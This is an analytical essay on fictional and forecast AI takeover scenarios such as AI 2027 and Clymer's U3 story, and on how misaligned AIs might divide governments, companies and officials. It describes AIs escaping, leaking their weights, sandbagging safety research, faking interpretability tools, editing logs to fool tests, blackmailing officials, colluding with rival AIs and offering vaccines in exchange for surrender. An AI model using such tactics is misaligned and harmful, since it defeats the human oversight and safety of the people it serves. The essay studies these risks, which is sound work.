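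Advisers who disagree with Agent-5 could also stop the build-up. In *AI 2027*, the President asks in August 2027 whether it is safe to put AIs into military command networks, but the reassurance he gets comes from OpenBrain, the company that makes them. OpenBrain keeps its older models as monitors, but two of them are obsolete and the third, Agent-4, is on Agent-5's side. A useful second opinion would have to come from people or models that Agent-5 had not influenced. They could test a claim without matching Agent-5's intelligence, by asking what evidence there should be if the claim were true and looking for it.

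The last chance to stop the race is for a leader to accept a pause. In November 2027 China is three months behind, and its General Secretary fears both American power and misaligned AI. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause development, and most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when America is winning, and he agrees with them and turns down the offer. Agent-5 already controls what evidence OpenBrain's overseers see, but it has not yet warned the military about Chinese weapons, and a government could easily refuse for the same reason without its influence.

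China's actual position in 2026 differs from the scenario, in which it wants a pause because it expects the gap to grow. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. A country that expects to catch up has little reason to freeze the gap. Beijing might change its mind if it fell further behind, but Washington would then be even less willing to stop.

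Shulman hopes for evidence that changes both governments' minds at once. He told Patel that if a pause could avert a 10% risk of catastrophe, it would clearly be worth spending a year or more on the most dangerous stage instead of a few months. But it is hard to get leaders to believe in the risk, and he thinks people tend to round a 1% risk down to zero. If researchers could show that an AI was planning a takeover, each government would have a stronger reason to stop. Each would also know its rival had seen the same evidence, and could be more confident that the rival would stop too.

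## Offering help to countries that fear being left behind

Most governments cannot compete in the race between the United States and China, and they will depend on whichever country wins it. Carl Shulman argued in the 2023 interview with Patel that this gives a misaligned AI something to offer them.

### Shulman's bargain

The AI Shulman describes has escaped, controls its own servers and can copy its weights abroad. It contacts the leaders of countries that lack a top AI model of their own and fear falling behind. If the United States and its allies are ahead, it might approach isolated states such as North Korea, or great powers such as China and Russia. It asks for workers and physical infrastructure to build robots or server farms under its own control, and supplies technology that helps the country catch up. Shulman thinks the knowledge inside such an AI may be "worth as much as the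 planet", so it could offer a great deal in return.

Shulman admitted that the two sides would find it hard to trust each other. The AI could ease this by providing some immediate benefits that the government can check. It could also point out that refusing would not remove the danger, because the leading powers would carry on and another country or organisation might accept.

Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He could imagine an AI getting a server farm by posing as the Yakuza, Japan's organised crime syndicates, and complaining that Amazon would not rent to them. But he hoped that even China and Russia would refuse to help if they knew they were dealing with an AI.

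Shulman described arguments, promises and threats the AI could use. It could ask why it should obey officials it had no part in electing. It could claim that it is not hostile to people and could easily treat its helpers well afterwards, which Shulman found "not totally unbelievable". An AI that had made both a deadly pathogen and the cure could save only those who surrendered. With enough hacking, it could track individual leaders and threaten to have them killed. It would also bargain better than any human politician, probably using stolen secrets about the person it was bargaining with.

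Patel's objection is weakest against the warning that others will accept, because that warning could persuade even a government that fully understands the danger. Suppose ten lagging countries receive the offer. Each would gain 3 by accepting and lose 100 in a takeover, and each acceptance raises the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. A country that accepts gains 3 and loses 1 from the added risk, whatever the others do. If all ten accept, each gains 3 and loses 10 from the added risk.

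The offer only works if each country that accepts it adds little to the danger. If one acceptance raised the chance of a takeover by five percentage points, a country would lose 5 to gain 3 and should refuse. Giving an AI its own robot factories probably adds a lot to that danger, so Patel's hope is reasonable for the deal that Shulman describes, though an AI might do better to ask for less.

The AI might also need very few countries to accept its help. Shulman said that an AI needs fewer human allies if it can make each of them much stronger. He recalled that American forces fought Iraqi tanks and planes with a casualty ratio of something like 100 to 1, largely because American weapons were smarter. An AI could give an ally similar advantages, for example by finding a rival's hidden nuclear submarines, until nobody dared to attack that ally. But the ally would have to survive until then,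 and the United States would have a strong reason to strike any country it caught building server farms for an escaped AI.

### Agent-4's letter

In the Compete for Control scenario, Agent-4 asks for much less than robot factories. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 without a struggle, which Kokotajlo has since called a flaw. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* mentions another rewrite in which Agent-4 escapes openly in October 2027 after discovering a plan to replace it.

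In the AI Futures Project's version, Agent-4 escapes more quietly. The President orders Agent-4 shut down in late October, after tests suggest that it is probably misaligned. By then Chinese hackers have stolen a copy with Agent-4's secret help, and it has allied with China's leading model. Before the Chinese company DeepCent freezes its copy too, Agent-4 sends its weights to a handful of crypto-mining farms and regional clouds around the world.

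Agent-4 now wants governments to run it, because they have most of the computing power and influence it needs. On November 5 it leaks its weights to GitHub, Hugging Face and other file-sharing sites, and to dozens of underground forums. American officials get them removed from the major platforms, but too late. Agent-4 isn't worried about who downloads the weights, because it can keep its goals even if someone retrains it, and it can refuse tasks that don't suit it or deliberately do them badly.

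Then the AI writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance, and that it cares about the interests of all nations. It accepts that leaders have reason not to trust it completely, but tells them to trust Washington even less. It warns that the Americans will have superintelligence within a year, and will then turn other countries into client states or dissolve them.

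Agent-4 offers these countries technology that would temporarily put them on par with the United States, so that they could press Washington to halt. It promises that host countries will see everything it does and can switch it off if it acts against their national interest. It also says that countries that decline will soon fall behind those that accept, and tells leaders who might be tempted that it can help them personally. The offer ends with installation instructions.

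Leaders could accept this offer without believing that Agent-4 is harmless, as long as they think it is less dangerous than depending on the United States. Agent-4 would not have to invent the fear of dependence, because the dependence already exists. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China hold about 90% of the world's computing power for frontier AI, and no other country produced any of the fifty highest-ranked models. Almost every other state uses such AI through cloud services and programming interfaces. Suppliers may ask for political concessions, such as limits on technology cooperation with China, in return for continued access. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted such terms from the United States.

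### The American counter-offer

The United States responds by threatening any government that runs Agent-4 with public condemnation, the expulsion of its diplomats and wide trade restrictions. For all other countries, it sets aside 15% of its AI computing power as a Sovereign Compute Fund. Members can use and customise Elara-3, a trustworthy model from the American company Elaris Labs, in a far more powerful version than the public gets. In return, they must let American auditors inspect their large data centres for signs of Agent-4, and the United States opens its own to foreign inspectors.

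Washington also offers seats on the committee that oversees American AI development to its closest allies, which are the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance plus Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel. These allies may vote only on certain high-stakes decisions, including any that could give the United States a decisive advantage in a global conflict.

The fund is generous. If the United States and China hold the same shares of the world's AI computing power as in *AI 2027* (70% and 10%), 15% of the American total is 10.5% of the world's, more than half of what all the other countries have together.

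The closest allies quickly accept and join the sanctions, and some other countries take their share of the fund. But over a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspections and cautiously begin to use Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. They think the fund would leave them dependent on the United States. Washington has not promised access to later models, but a government with Agent-4's weights can run them on its own machines whatever Washington decides.

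India and Pakistan, longtime nuclear rivals, both become hosts of Agent-4. The same AI works for both, so neither gains an advantage over the other, and neither could easily give it up while the other kept using it.

Agent-4 then makes governments more dependent on it. It secretly strengthens hackers, terrorists and crime syndicates, while governments that use it for policing and cyberdefence see crime fall sharply. If someone connects it to a crime, it claims that the criminals tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. A real government might struggle to detect this deception. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a tabletop exercise in which participants advised the US president after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

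Agent-4 and its Chinese ally also spread anti-American stories through tens of thousands of fake accounts. As governments come to expect war, many put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drones and cruise missiles, and it secretly plants backdoors in other governments' military software. It doesn't get into any country's nuclear command system.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) offers some support for the idea that frightened governments give AI more power. It argues that a misaligned AI becomes more dangerous as people give it sensitive data, the power to issue commands and more autonomy, and that they are most likely to do this in fragile states with long-running conflicts, where AI's help is most valuable. This argument fits Pakistan or Iran better than Brazil, which is not at war. The paper also acknowledges that AI could strengthen institutions if it assists human oversight instead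 of replacing it.

### A strike that does not start a war

By late November, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally see only a 10% chance of takeover, and much of that chance depends on humans quarreling with each other. They could gather more weapons by waiting, but the United States has far more chips and would soon make Elara-3 much stronger than either of them. They decide to escalate the crisis now, knowing that they already have enough power to bargain if that fails.

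On December 4 an Iranian drone swarm hits a large Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the attack defensive and says more attacks will follow until the United States stops developing AI. Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response.

American leaders have just regained a narrow lead and are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 persuades them not to, arguing that the two AIs are behind many of the threats and do not fear retaliation as people do. The AIs expect American progress to make them irrelevant anyway, and they think control of the world is worth risking destruction. Washington destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there. The AIs conclude that they probably can't cause a war big enough to cripple humanity's defences, and offer Elara-3 a deal to divide up outer space instead.

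American restraint could greatly reduce the AIs' chance of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that a world war has a 20% chance of breaking out, and that the AIs would win 40% of the time after such a war but only 2.5% of the time without one. Their overall chance of winning is then 10%. If American restraint cuts the chance of war to 5%, their overall chance falls to about 4%.

Less than two months after the scenario appeared, Iran did strike American-owned data centres in the Gulf. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon sites, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. The attacks forced the sites offline and disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps. Experts believe this was the first time anyone had deliberately targeted data centres in air strikes. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike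 was meant to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work.

Veld therefore picked a plausible attacker and target. But Iran was already at war with the United States in March 2026, so the real strikes can't show whether such an attack would start a war. There is also no sign that an AI encouraged the strikes. Iran said it attacked the data centres because of their military use, whereas in the scenario it wants to slow AI development.

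Countries that host Agent-4 have the same weakness. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as saying that destroying some of a data centre's cooling units can take it fully offline. The United States could presumably bomb the data centres where Agent-4 runs, but some of them are in Russia, India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons. Bombing them might start the war that the AIs want.

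### Vaccines in exchange for surrender

U3, the AI in Clymer's story, makes its offer from a much stronger position. Its pathogens have already killed 20% of the world's population, and people expect the figure to reach 50% within two weeks. U3 contacts heads of state in their underground shelters and offers vaccines and disease-resistant crops to any country that surrenders.

Some governments refuse on principle, or because they do not trust the AI that is killing their people. China and the United States ignore the offer, but Russia accepts. U3's representatives bring samples to the Kremlin, Russian officials confirm that the samples are genuine, and the government surrenders completely. U3's soldiers then put an explosive around President Putin's neck, under his shirt.

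U3's offer of vaccines to the Russians is close to Shulman's idea of an AI that releases a disease and gives the cure only to those who surrender. The Russians can check the vaccines, as Shulman suggested, but they can't check how U3 will treat them later or hold it to any promise once they have surrendered. A leader might still accept, since refusing means half the population will die.

The scene is weak evidence that lagging countries would help an AI take power, because U3 is already winning when it makes the offer. U3 may still gain from the surrender, since American and Chinese nuclear missiles then hit Russian cities. Clymer does not say whether U3 planned this.

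### Whether a government would believe the offer

A government that tried out Agent-4 would soon learn whether it was useful, but its loyalty would be much harder to judge. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that Agent-4 is honest and give it a few weeks of low-stakes work. An honest AI would do the work well, and so would a misaligned one that wanted more responsibility. Good results should therefore not change the officials' estimate, although they might find this hard to accept if they have come to rely on the AI.

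The promise that hosts can switch Agent-4 off is only partly true. A host can shut down its own servers, but Agent-4 would still be running in other countries, and any backdoors it had planted in the host's military software would remain. A country that switched it off alone would also fall behind its neighbours, as Agent-4 warned in its letter.

Patel hoped that governments would not be so stupid, but a leader can accept a deal that is bad for the country without being stupid. A president who fears losing power might value Agent-4's personal help far more than the country would. That would raise the gain from accepting in the earlier calculation without changing the risk.

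There are also good reasons to doubt that so many governments would accept. Brazil and India could lose a lot from American trade restrictions. Officials there would know that Agent-4 had made itself available to criminals as well as governments, which is strange behaviour for an AI that claims to care about all nations. Veld describes no argument about this inside the host governments, although real governments would probably argue fiercely. Militaries also go from giving Agent-4 low-stakes tasks to letting it aim missiles in only a few weeks, which is very fast even in a crisis.

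Readers raised similar doubts on the AI Futures Project's blog in early 2026. One thought the scenario relied too heavily on stolen weights and on governments being willing to give up negotiating power. Veld did not address that point directly but agreed that events were unlikely to unfold exactly as written. Another reader asked why other countries would sign the treaty that ends the crisis. Veld answered that they would probably be suspicious but had little choice, and that superhumanly persuasive AIs would all be urging them to sign.

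Much therefore depends on how persuasive such AIs would be. Veld says the scenario assumes a larger role for AI persuasion and manipulation than *AI 2027* does. Shulman was more cautious in 2023, telling Patel that people put up "a lot of resistance to persuasion" and treating propaganda as one of many tools that might tip the balance. Agent-4's letter would take less persuasive skill than most propaganda because many of its readers already fear American power, but persuading them to hand over their weapons would take much more.

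Agent-4 also can't give its hosts lasting equality with the United States. They know that the Americans, who have far more chips, will eventually overtake them. Some hosts use Agent-4 to launch cyberattacks on American AI development. Veld told a reader that a longer draft had put the resulting slowdown at about 10%, but the reader thought it could be much larger because attackers could also target power supplies and employees. Either way, the hosts mainly gain time and bargaining power, which could still be worth having for a country with no other way to influence the race.

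### Competing with the offer

The United States responds only after Agent-4 has written to everyone, and its response includes threats. The sanctions may make hosting more costly, but they also make it easier to believe Agent-4's claim that Washington wants to dominate other countries. Offering the same computing power before any AI had escaped would have looked less like an attempt to buy loyalty.

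A rival offer doesn't have to match everything the AI promises. In the calculation with ten countries, accepting the AI's offer is worth 3 but adds 1 in risk, so a competing offer worth a little more than 2 should be enough. A leader who thinks Washington invented the danger would need an offer worth more than 3. Convincing governments that the AI is misaligned therefore means a smaller offer can win them over.

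Washington also makes its best offer, seats on the oversight committee, to close allies that were unlikely to host Agent-4 anyway. India and Brazil object to depending on the United States, and computing power that it could withdraw does little about that. A vote on American decisions, or a binding promise of access to later models, would address their objection better. Either would also require the United States to give up some control, which may be why Washington offers neither in the story.

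The inspections may not work either. Auditors look for a "fingerprint" that identifies Agent-4, and Veld is very unsure that this method could withstand an AI trying to defeat it. If it could not, inspectors would have to check everything that ran in a country's large data centres. Even more governments might refuse that, especially if all the inspectors were American.

Countries could also agree on inspections and shared benefits before any AI escapes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contains a short story in which an American company builds an AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. The agreement could also give China access to the previous generation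 of models, or a share of the economic gains. A country with these rights would have less reason to listen to Agent-4, because it could already see what the Americans were doing and would profit from some of it.

US restraint after the strike does more to stop the AIs than the fund or the sanctions, but the scenario makes restraint easier than it might be. Veld assumes that the US government reacts somewhat more competently than in *AI 2027*, and the advice to hold back comes from a trustworthy AI that is narrowly ahead of its opponents. When a reader expected officials not to care until it was too late, Veld replied by giving "a lot of probability mass" to an inadequate or misguided government response. Kokotajlo suggested that the United States might instead have kept racing and "won everything", or that a third world war might have broken out.

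## Using rivalries between companies, officials and researchers

In the plots described so far, each country mostly acts as one player. But a government deciding whether to switch off an AI depends on companies that compete with each other, officials who compete for influence, and researchers who disagree about the evidence. The AIs in these scenarios start very few of these conflicts but benefit a great deal from them.

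### Warnings from a competitor

In Clymer's story, OpenEye's closest American competitors are four months behind it. Some of their AIs are loyal to their makers and tell officials that the lie detectors OpenEye uses on U3 don't work. Claudius, a model from the rival company Arthropodic, accuses U3 of hiding its misalignment. The accusation is true, and U3, which controls the results of every experiment at OpenEye, has been making bad detection methods look good. Officials ignore the warnings because they want to beat China and think OpenEye's competitors have "every incentive" to call it reckless.

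U3 did not create the competition between the companies, and in Clymer's story it plays no part in persuading the officials. It sabotages the experiments beforehand, and afterwards it breaks into data centres and replaces Claudius and other rival AIs with imitations that share U3's goals, except where the rivals are too well defended. The imitation Claudius presumably stops complaining, which would make the original warning look like a sales tactic.

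The officials' reasoning is partly sound. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that U3 is misaligned. A competitor's AI might raise the alarm 90% of the time if U3 were misaligned and 60% of the time if it were not, since the alarm helps the competitor either way. Its warning should raise the officials' estimate only to about 27%. If the same warning came from someone with nothing to gain, who would also raise the alarm 90% of the time if U3 were misaligned but only 10% of the time if it were not, the estimate should rise to about 69%.

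A competitor's warning therefore deserves less weight, but the officials give it none. They could also have tested the claim about lie detectors without trusting Claudius, by training a model to lie and seeing whether OpenEye's detectors caught it. They would have needed machines that had never run OpenEye's code, because U3's malware spreads with that code.

American officials have already dismissed real warnings about AI as self-interested. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending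 regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

A month later Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, Smith (2025) reported. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's own model, Claude. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. LeCun thought the aim was to regulate open-source models out of existence.

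LeCun's reply was open to the same suspicion, because Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open models. A security consultant quoted in The Stack had a better objection, that Anthropic had given defenders no technical traces of the attack to look for. That objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and Anthropic could have answered it by publishing more.

These cases only partly match Clymer's plot. Clark was worried about AI in general, and the November report concerned misuse of Anthropic's own model, so neither case involved accusing a rival's AI. There is no sign that an AI encouraged anyone to dismiss Clark's concerns or the report. But the cases show how readily people suspect a company's motives, even when it reports problems with its own product.

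Competitors who warn together should be harder to dismiss, since they can't all be trying to slow the leader. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their employers might still all gain from rules that kept newcomers out. In September, Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He preferred product liability to a system of official approvals as a way to discipline AI companies, and said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

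Sacks's demand is a fair test of sincerity because a company that believes its AI is dangerous can stop without a law. But a company that refuses may still believe its warning, since it alone would bear the losses from stopping while its competitors carried on.

### Two AIs that test each other

In the AI Futures Project's Compete for Control scenario, a whistleblower in October 2027 leaks a memo in which OpenBrain researchers explain why they suspect Agent-4. Some officials call the accusation science fiction, and others want more evidence. To try to settle the matter, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival AI, Elaris Labs' Elara-3, to test each other.

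The Department of Energy collects both AIs' complete memories and output logs and gives them to isolated copies of the two models. Over a week the AIs run hundreds of tests that would take human researchers months to devise. They decode each other's memories, set each other real tasks and watch for sabotage, and search each other's networks for signs of deception.

Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, including evidence that it helped China steal it. Agent-4 also points out whatever looks most suspicious in Elara-3's actions and reasoning. The human scientists cannot tell from the results which AI is right.

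For this to work, Agent-4 only has to make Elara-3 look almost as guilty as itself, and the records of a large AI probably always contain something odd. Elaris had also seen misaligned behaviour in its earlier experiments with the kind of reasoning Elara-3 uses, so Agent-4 would not have to invent grounds for doubt.

Elaris and OpenBrain were commercial rivals before the test, and Elaris was already absorbing a third company, NeuroMorph, to catch up. Soon after the test, the President uses emergency powers to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose AI had helped to condemn OpenBrain's Agent-4. Veld does not discuss how this would look to outsiders, but the sale would help anyone who wanted to argue that the test was rigged.

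Agent-4's tampering fails in Washington. The White House decides that it cannot keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" and orders its shutdown, while Elara-3 continues under strict controls. The doubts are more useful to Agent-4 in Beijing, where researchers rely on DeepCent's AI, already Agent-4's ally, to interpret the published results. It steers them towards doubt, and most remain unsure but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two. China's leaders like the explanation that the Americans shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve American ambitions.

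In this scenario, competition between American companies helps both Agent-4 and its human opponents. It gives the humans an examiner able to follow what Agent-4 does, and a replacement once Agent-4 is gone. Veld points out that having more leading companies means more variety among AIs, which makes it likelier both that at least one is aligned and that at least one is not. Veld is unsure which effect matters more.

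The test would have been stronger if the government or another organisation had copied the behavioural logs as Agent-4 produced them, because Agent-4 could not then have edited them later without leaving a mismatch. Congress had already passed a law requiring AI companies to give the Department of Energy their models' weights for security checks, but the logs stayed at OpenBrain, where Agent-4 was heavily involved in cybersecurity.

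### The 6–4 vote

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has no close American rival, so the argument over Agent-4 takes place inside the company and then in a committee. In September 2027, researchers find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if the noise were disrupting a deliberate effort to do it badly. Monitoring of its internal activity also shows it thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work doesn't call for it. Each finding could be a fluke, but together they worry the safety team, which sets out the evidence in a memo.

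In "AI 2027", OpenBrain's safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. The team has also deliberately trained misaligned models and found that its methods could not reliably detect or remove the misalignment. A clean test result would therefore prove little, but this doesn't show that Agent-4 is misaligned. Colleagues reply that the monitoring tools often give false alarms and that Agent-4 could do little harm under supervision. Meanwhile, the rival company DeepCent is only two months behind.

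In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest, and settles for an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and the extra measures remove the warning signs without fixing the problem.

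The two endings of *AI 2027* branch at this vote, and the committee members divide largely without Agent-4's help. Agent-4 did weaken the evidence by recognising tests and deliberately doing badly at the research most likely to expose it. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company would not catch such scheming. But they describe no attempt by Agent-4 to influence the committee, and it did not invent the competition with China.

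Members could agree about the evidence and still vote differently. Suppose a pause is justified when the chance of takeover, multiplied by the harm of takeover, exceeds the harm of losing the lead to China. A member who thinks losing the lead would be a fifth as bad as takeover should vote to pause if the chance of takeover is above 20%. A member who thinks it would be three-fifths as bad should do so only above 60%. If both put the chance at 30%, the first votes to pause and the second votes to continue.

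In the Compete for Control scenario, the White House acts on a "more likely than not" standard, or 50%. This is a high threshold if takeover is much worse than losing a race, but it still leads to a shutdown, whereas some members of the committee in *AI 2027* seem to want something close to proof.

Foreign calls for a pause probably don't help the safety team either. European leaders demand one, and Russia and China join them, while Chinese and Russian propaganda bots encourage the American backlash against AI. China is behind and would gain from a pause, so American officials can discount its demand for the same reason that Clymer's officials discount Claudius.

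Agent-5 arrives in November and plays a much more active part. It uses OpenBrain's emails and internal messages to work out what evidence would make the committee stop, and ensures that none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading AI thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but wrongly shows Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. Anyone who suspects a trick now sounds like a conspiracy theorist. The committee is easy to convince because it has already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since.

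In *AI 2027*, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly by December, and most use it for hours every day. Agent-5 trades favours between them, for example by mentioning what a certain senator wants and suggesting that she might offer her support in return. Ordinary lobbying skill would be enough for this, according to the scenario. Agent-5 may also blackmail an official who holds out, but only if it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

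Officials also unintentionally pressure each other to use Agent-5. It has become the best tool for ambitious people in Washington, so officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do, and other people call them luddites or dinosaurs. An official who distrusts Agent-5 therefore has to either use it or lose influence over whether to keep it.

### Criminals, cults and terrorists

U3 and Agent-4 also recruit people who already live outside the law. In the months before its biological attack, U3 finds criminal groups and cult leaders it can easily manipulate, and sends them vaccines or protective suits. Once the disease has spread, U3 offers to save them if they help it to "build a better world". They work in its hidden bases, making radios, cameras and vaccines under constant surveillance, and anyone who talks of rebellion disappears.

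These recruits supply labour but do not divide U3's opponents, whose societies are already collapsing. U3's more important helpers don't know whom they are working for. Before the attack, U3 sets up biotech companies with real employees and boards of directors. Laboratory workers in Moscow take instructions through earbuds and believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Recruiting this way seems safer, because workers who don't know about the plan can't reveal it.

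Agent-4 sets people against each other by secretly helping criminals so that governments come to depend on it. It also works with a few terrorist groups that begin to make dangerous viruses. Governments and criminals were fighting long before Agent-4 existed, but it widens the conflict and supplies both sides. Veld gives this as an example of an advantage that misaligned AIs have, because Elara-3 would either never consider such a plan or ask for permission first.

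Each group Agent-4 helps increases its risk of exposure. If each group has an independent 10% chance of containing an informer who learns what Agent-4 is doing, the chance that at least one of seven groups does is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. Agent-4's excuse that criminals tricked it is also more believable if it has helped one group than if it has helped seven.

Investigators could also compare where crime rises across countries. If criminals were simply misusing the leaked weights, the extra crime should appear wherever there are skilled criminals. If Agent-4 were choosing whom to help, crime might rise fastest where governments were still deciding whether to adopt it. No single police force would see this pattern, so governments would have to compare their figures.

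### When the AI calms politics

Agent-5 doesn't use criminals and mostly follows the rules. Under its influence, American politics becomes "friendlier and less partisan" by the end of 2027. In 2028 people lose their jobs to AI, but Agent-5's copies in government manage the change so well that the workers are happy to be replaced. The politicians it advises become unusually generous to people who have lost out.

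In December 2027, Agent-5 considers a coup, which it could plausibly attempt by pushing an already unsettled country to breaking point and using the crisis as a pretext. It decides against this because people could probably still switch it off. It cares more about reliability than speed, and gaining influence gradually through existing institutions is safer. The following year it frightens generals about China, but it has little reason to set Americans against each other.

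The events of October in AI 2027 suggest that domestic quarrels can be bad for an AI. When politicians are most divided, a newspaper publishes the memo, Congress demands documents, and four committee members vote to stop Agent-4. An opposition party has a motive to investigate the government, even if mainly to embarrass it. By December, politics are friendlier and fewer people have a reason to investigate.

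The public also stops listening to the safety researchers, without anyone having to turn it against them, because the disasters they predicted have not happened. By 2028 people joke about the researchers. Some researchers admit that they were wrong, while others repeat arguments that sound more and more like conspiracy theories. Even people who are suspicious of Agent-5 often become less so after long conversations with it.

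In the opening story of MIT professor Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which also appears in *Nautilus* as "The Last Invention of Man", a secret group called the Omegas uses a confined AI, Prometheus, to take over the world. In politically divided countries, the Omegas launch news channels for each faction that seem to have different owners, and slowly win each faction's trust.

About two years after Prometheus starts up, the channels begin pushing every audience towards the political centre and trying to defuse old conflicts, including those between the United States and Russia and between India and Pakistan. Documentaries in rival countries present the origins of a conflict more fairly, and news stories explain who on the viewers' own side profits from it. Likeable characters from the other country start to appear in popular shows.

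The Omegas want peace partly because it weakens governments. Their media promote seven slogans, including calls to cut taxes, public services and military spending. The hidden aim is to erode every existing centre of power. As conflicts fade, armies seem less necessary. An alliance of Omega companies takes over services that states used to provide and eventually acts as a world government.

In *Life 3.0*, unlike the other stories, people give the orders. The Omegas are a small group who seize power with an obedient AI, Prometheus, which they keep off the internet for fear that it will escape. A misaligned AI could use the same method if it controlled the media companies itself. The Omegas also do not rely only on persuasion. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of humanity earned about 4% of the world's income, so the Omegas could win its loyalty with a modest share of their profits. This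 makes the public calm easier to believe than if it came from television alone.

In Tegmark's peaceful world, the opposition is still divided. Many powerful people lose money and influence, but events move too fast for them to organise, and they cannot agree on what to demand. Failing industries compete for limited government bailouts. The Omegas adopt most of the political right's slogans, while the left opposes the cuts to public services but welcomes smaller armies and less poverty.

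## Whether rival AIs would side with each other against humans

Most of these scenarios assume that governments, companies and officials distrust each other too much to act together, while AIs with different goals, built by rival companies, make a deal and keep it. Without this collusion (secret cooperation between AIs against the people who run them), divide-and-rule would work much less well, because people could divide the AIs in return.

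### The bargains in the scenarios

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, only DeepCent-2, the Chinese company's AI, understands in early 2028 what its rival Agent-5 is doing. It is slightly superhuman and suspicious of Agent-5, and it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do itself. The two AIs have somewhat different goals, so they are not automatically allies, but they agree to support each other against humans.

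In 2029 the arms race that the AIs encouraged ends in a peace treaty. The AIs propose its main condition, that both countries replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which will want America and China to flourish. The two countries' AIs design the new model and its chips together, so each government believes its own side has checked the other's work. Under international monitoring, the Americans then replace every chip running Agent-5, and the Chinese replace every chip running their own AI.

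Consensus-1 is really a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, with goals inherited from both, and no rival remains to expose it. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not explain how the world is then divided between the two AIs' goals, "because it didn't seem important". But the division matters a good deal to whether the alliance would last that long, since the partners would be most likely to fight over it.

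In the AI Futures Project's Compete for Control scenario, two rival AIs ally earlier. After Chinese hackers steal Agent-4, DeepCent's staff give the copy to their own AI, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and is wary of both Agent-4 and the staff. It talks secretly with a few copies of Agent-4 and chooses to cooperate. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs then work throughout DeepCent's operations, an arrangement Veld compares to a corporate merger. Deep-1 gains Agent-4's knowledge of algorithms, and Agent-4 gains computing power and a powerful ally. By the time DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4, its own AI, now renamed Deep-2, is nearly as capable as Agent-4.

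In December, when the United States refuses to be drawn into a world war, Deep-2 and Agent-4 offer a settlement to Elara-3, which is aligned, meaning it really wants what its makers intended. Deep-2 gets 50% of outer space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth. Deep-2's share is twice Agent-4's because Deep-2 has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any country hosting Agent-4.

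The misaligned AIs get a remarkably good deal, given that they would probably lose a war. They put their chance of takeover at 10% at most, so if they value space in proportion to how much of it they get, they should accept any share above 10%. The Americans should concede 75% only if a guaranteed quarter of space is worth more to them than a 90% chance of all of it after a terrible war. According to Veld, Elara-3 concedes this much because it hates the death a war would cause and is as cautious as the people it represents. Even so, it could presumably have bargained harder.

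### DeepCent-2's betrayal of China

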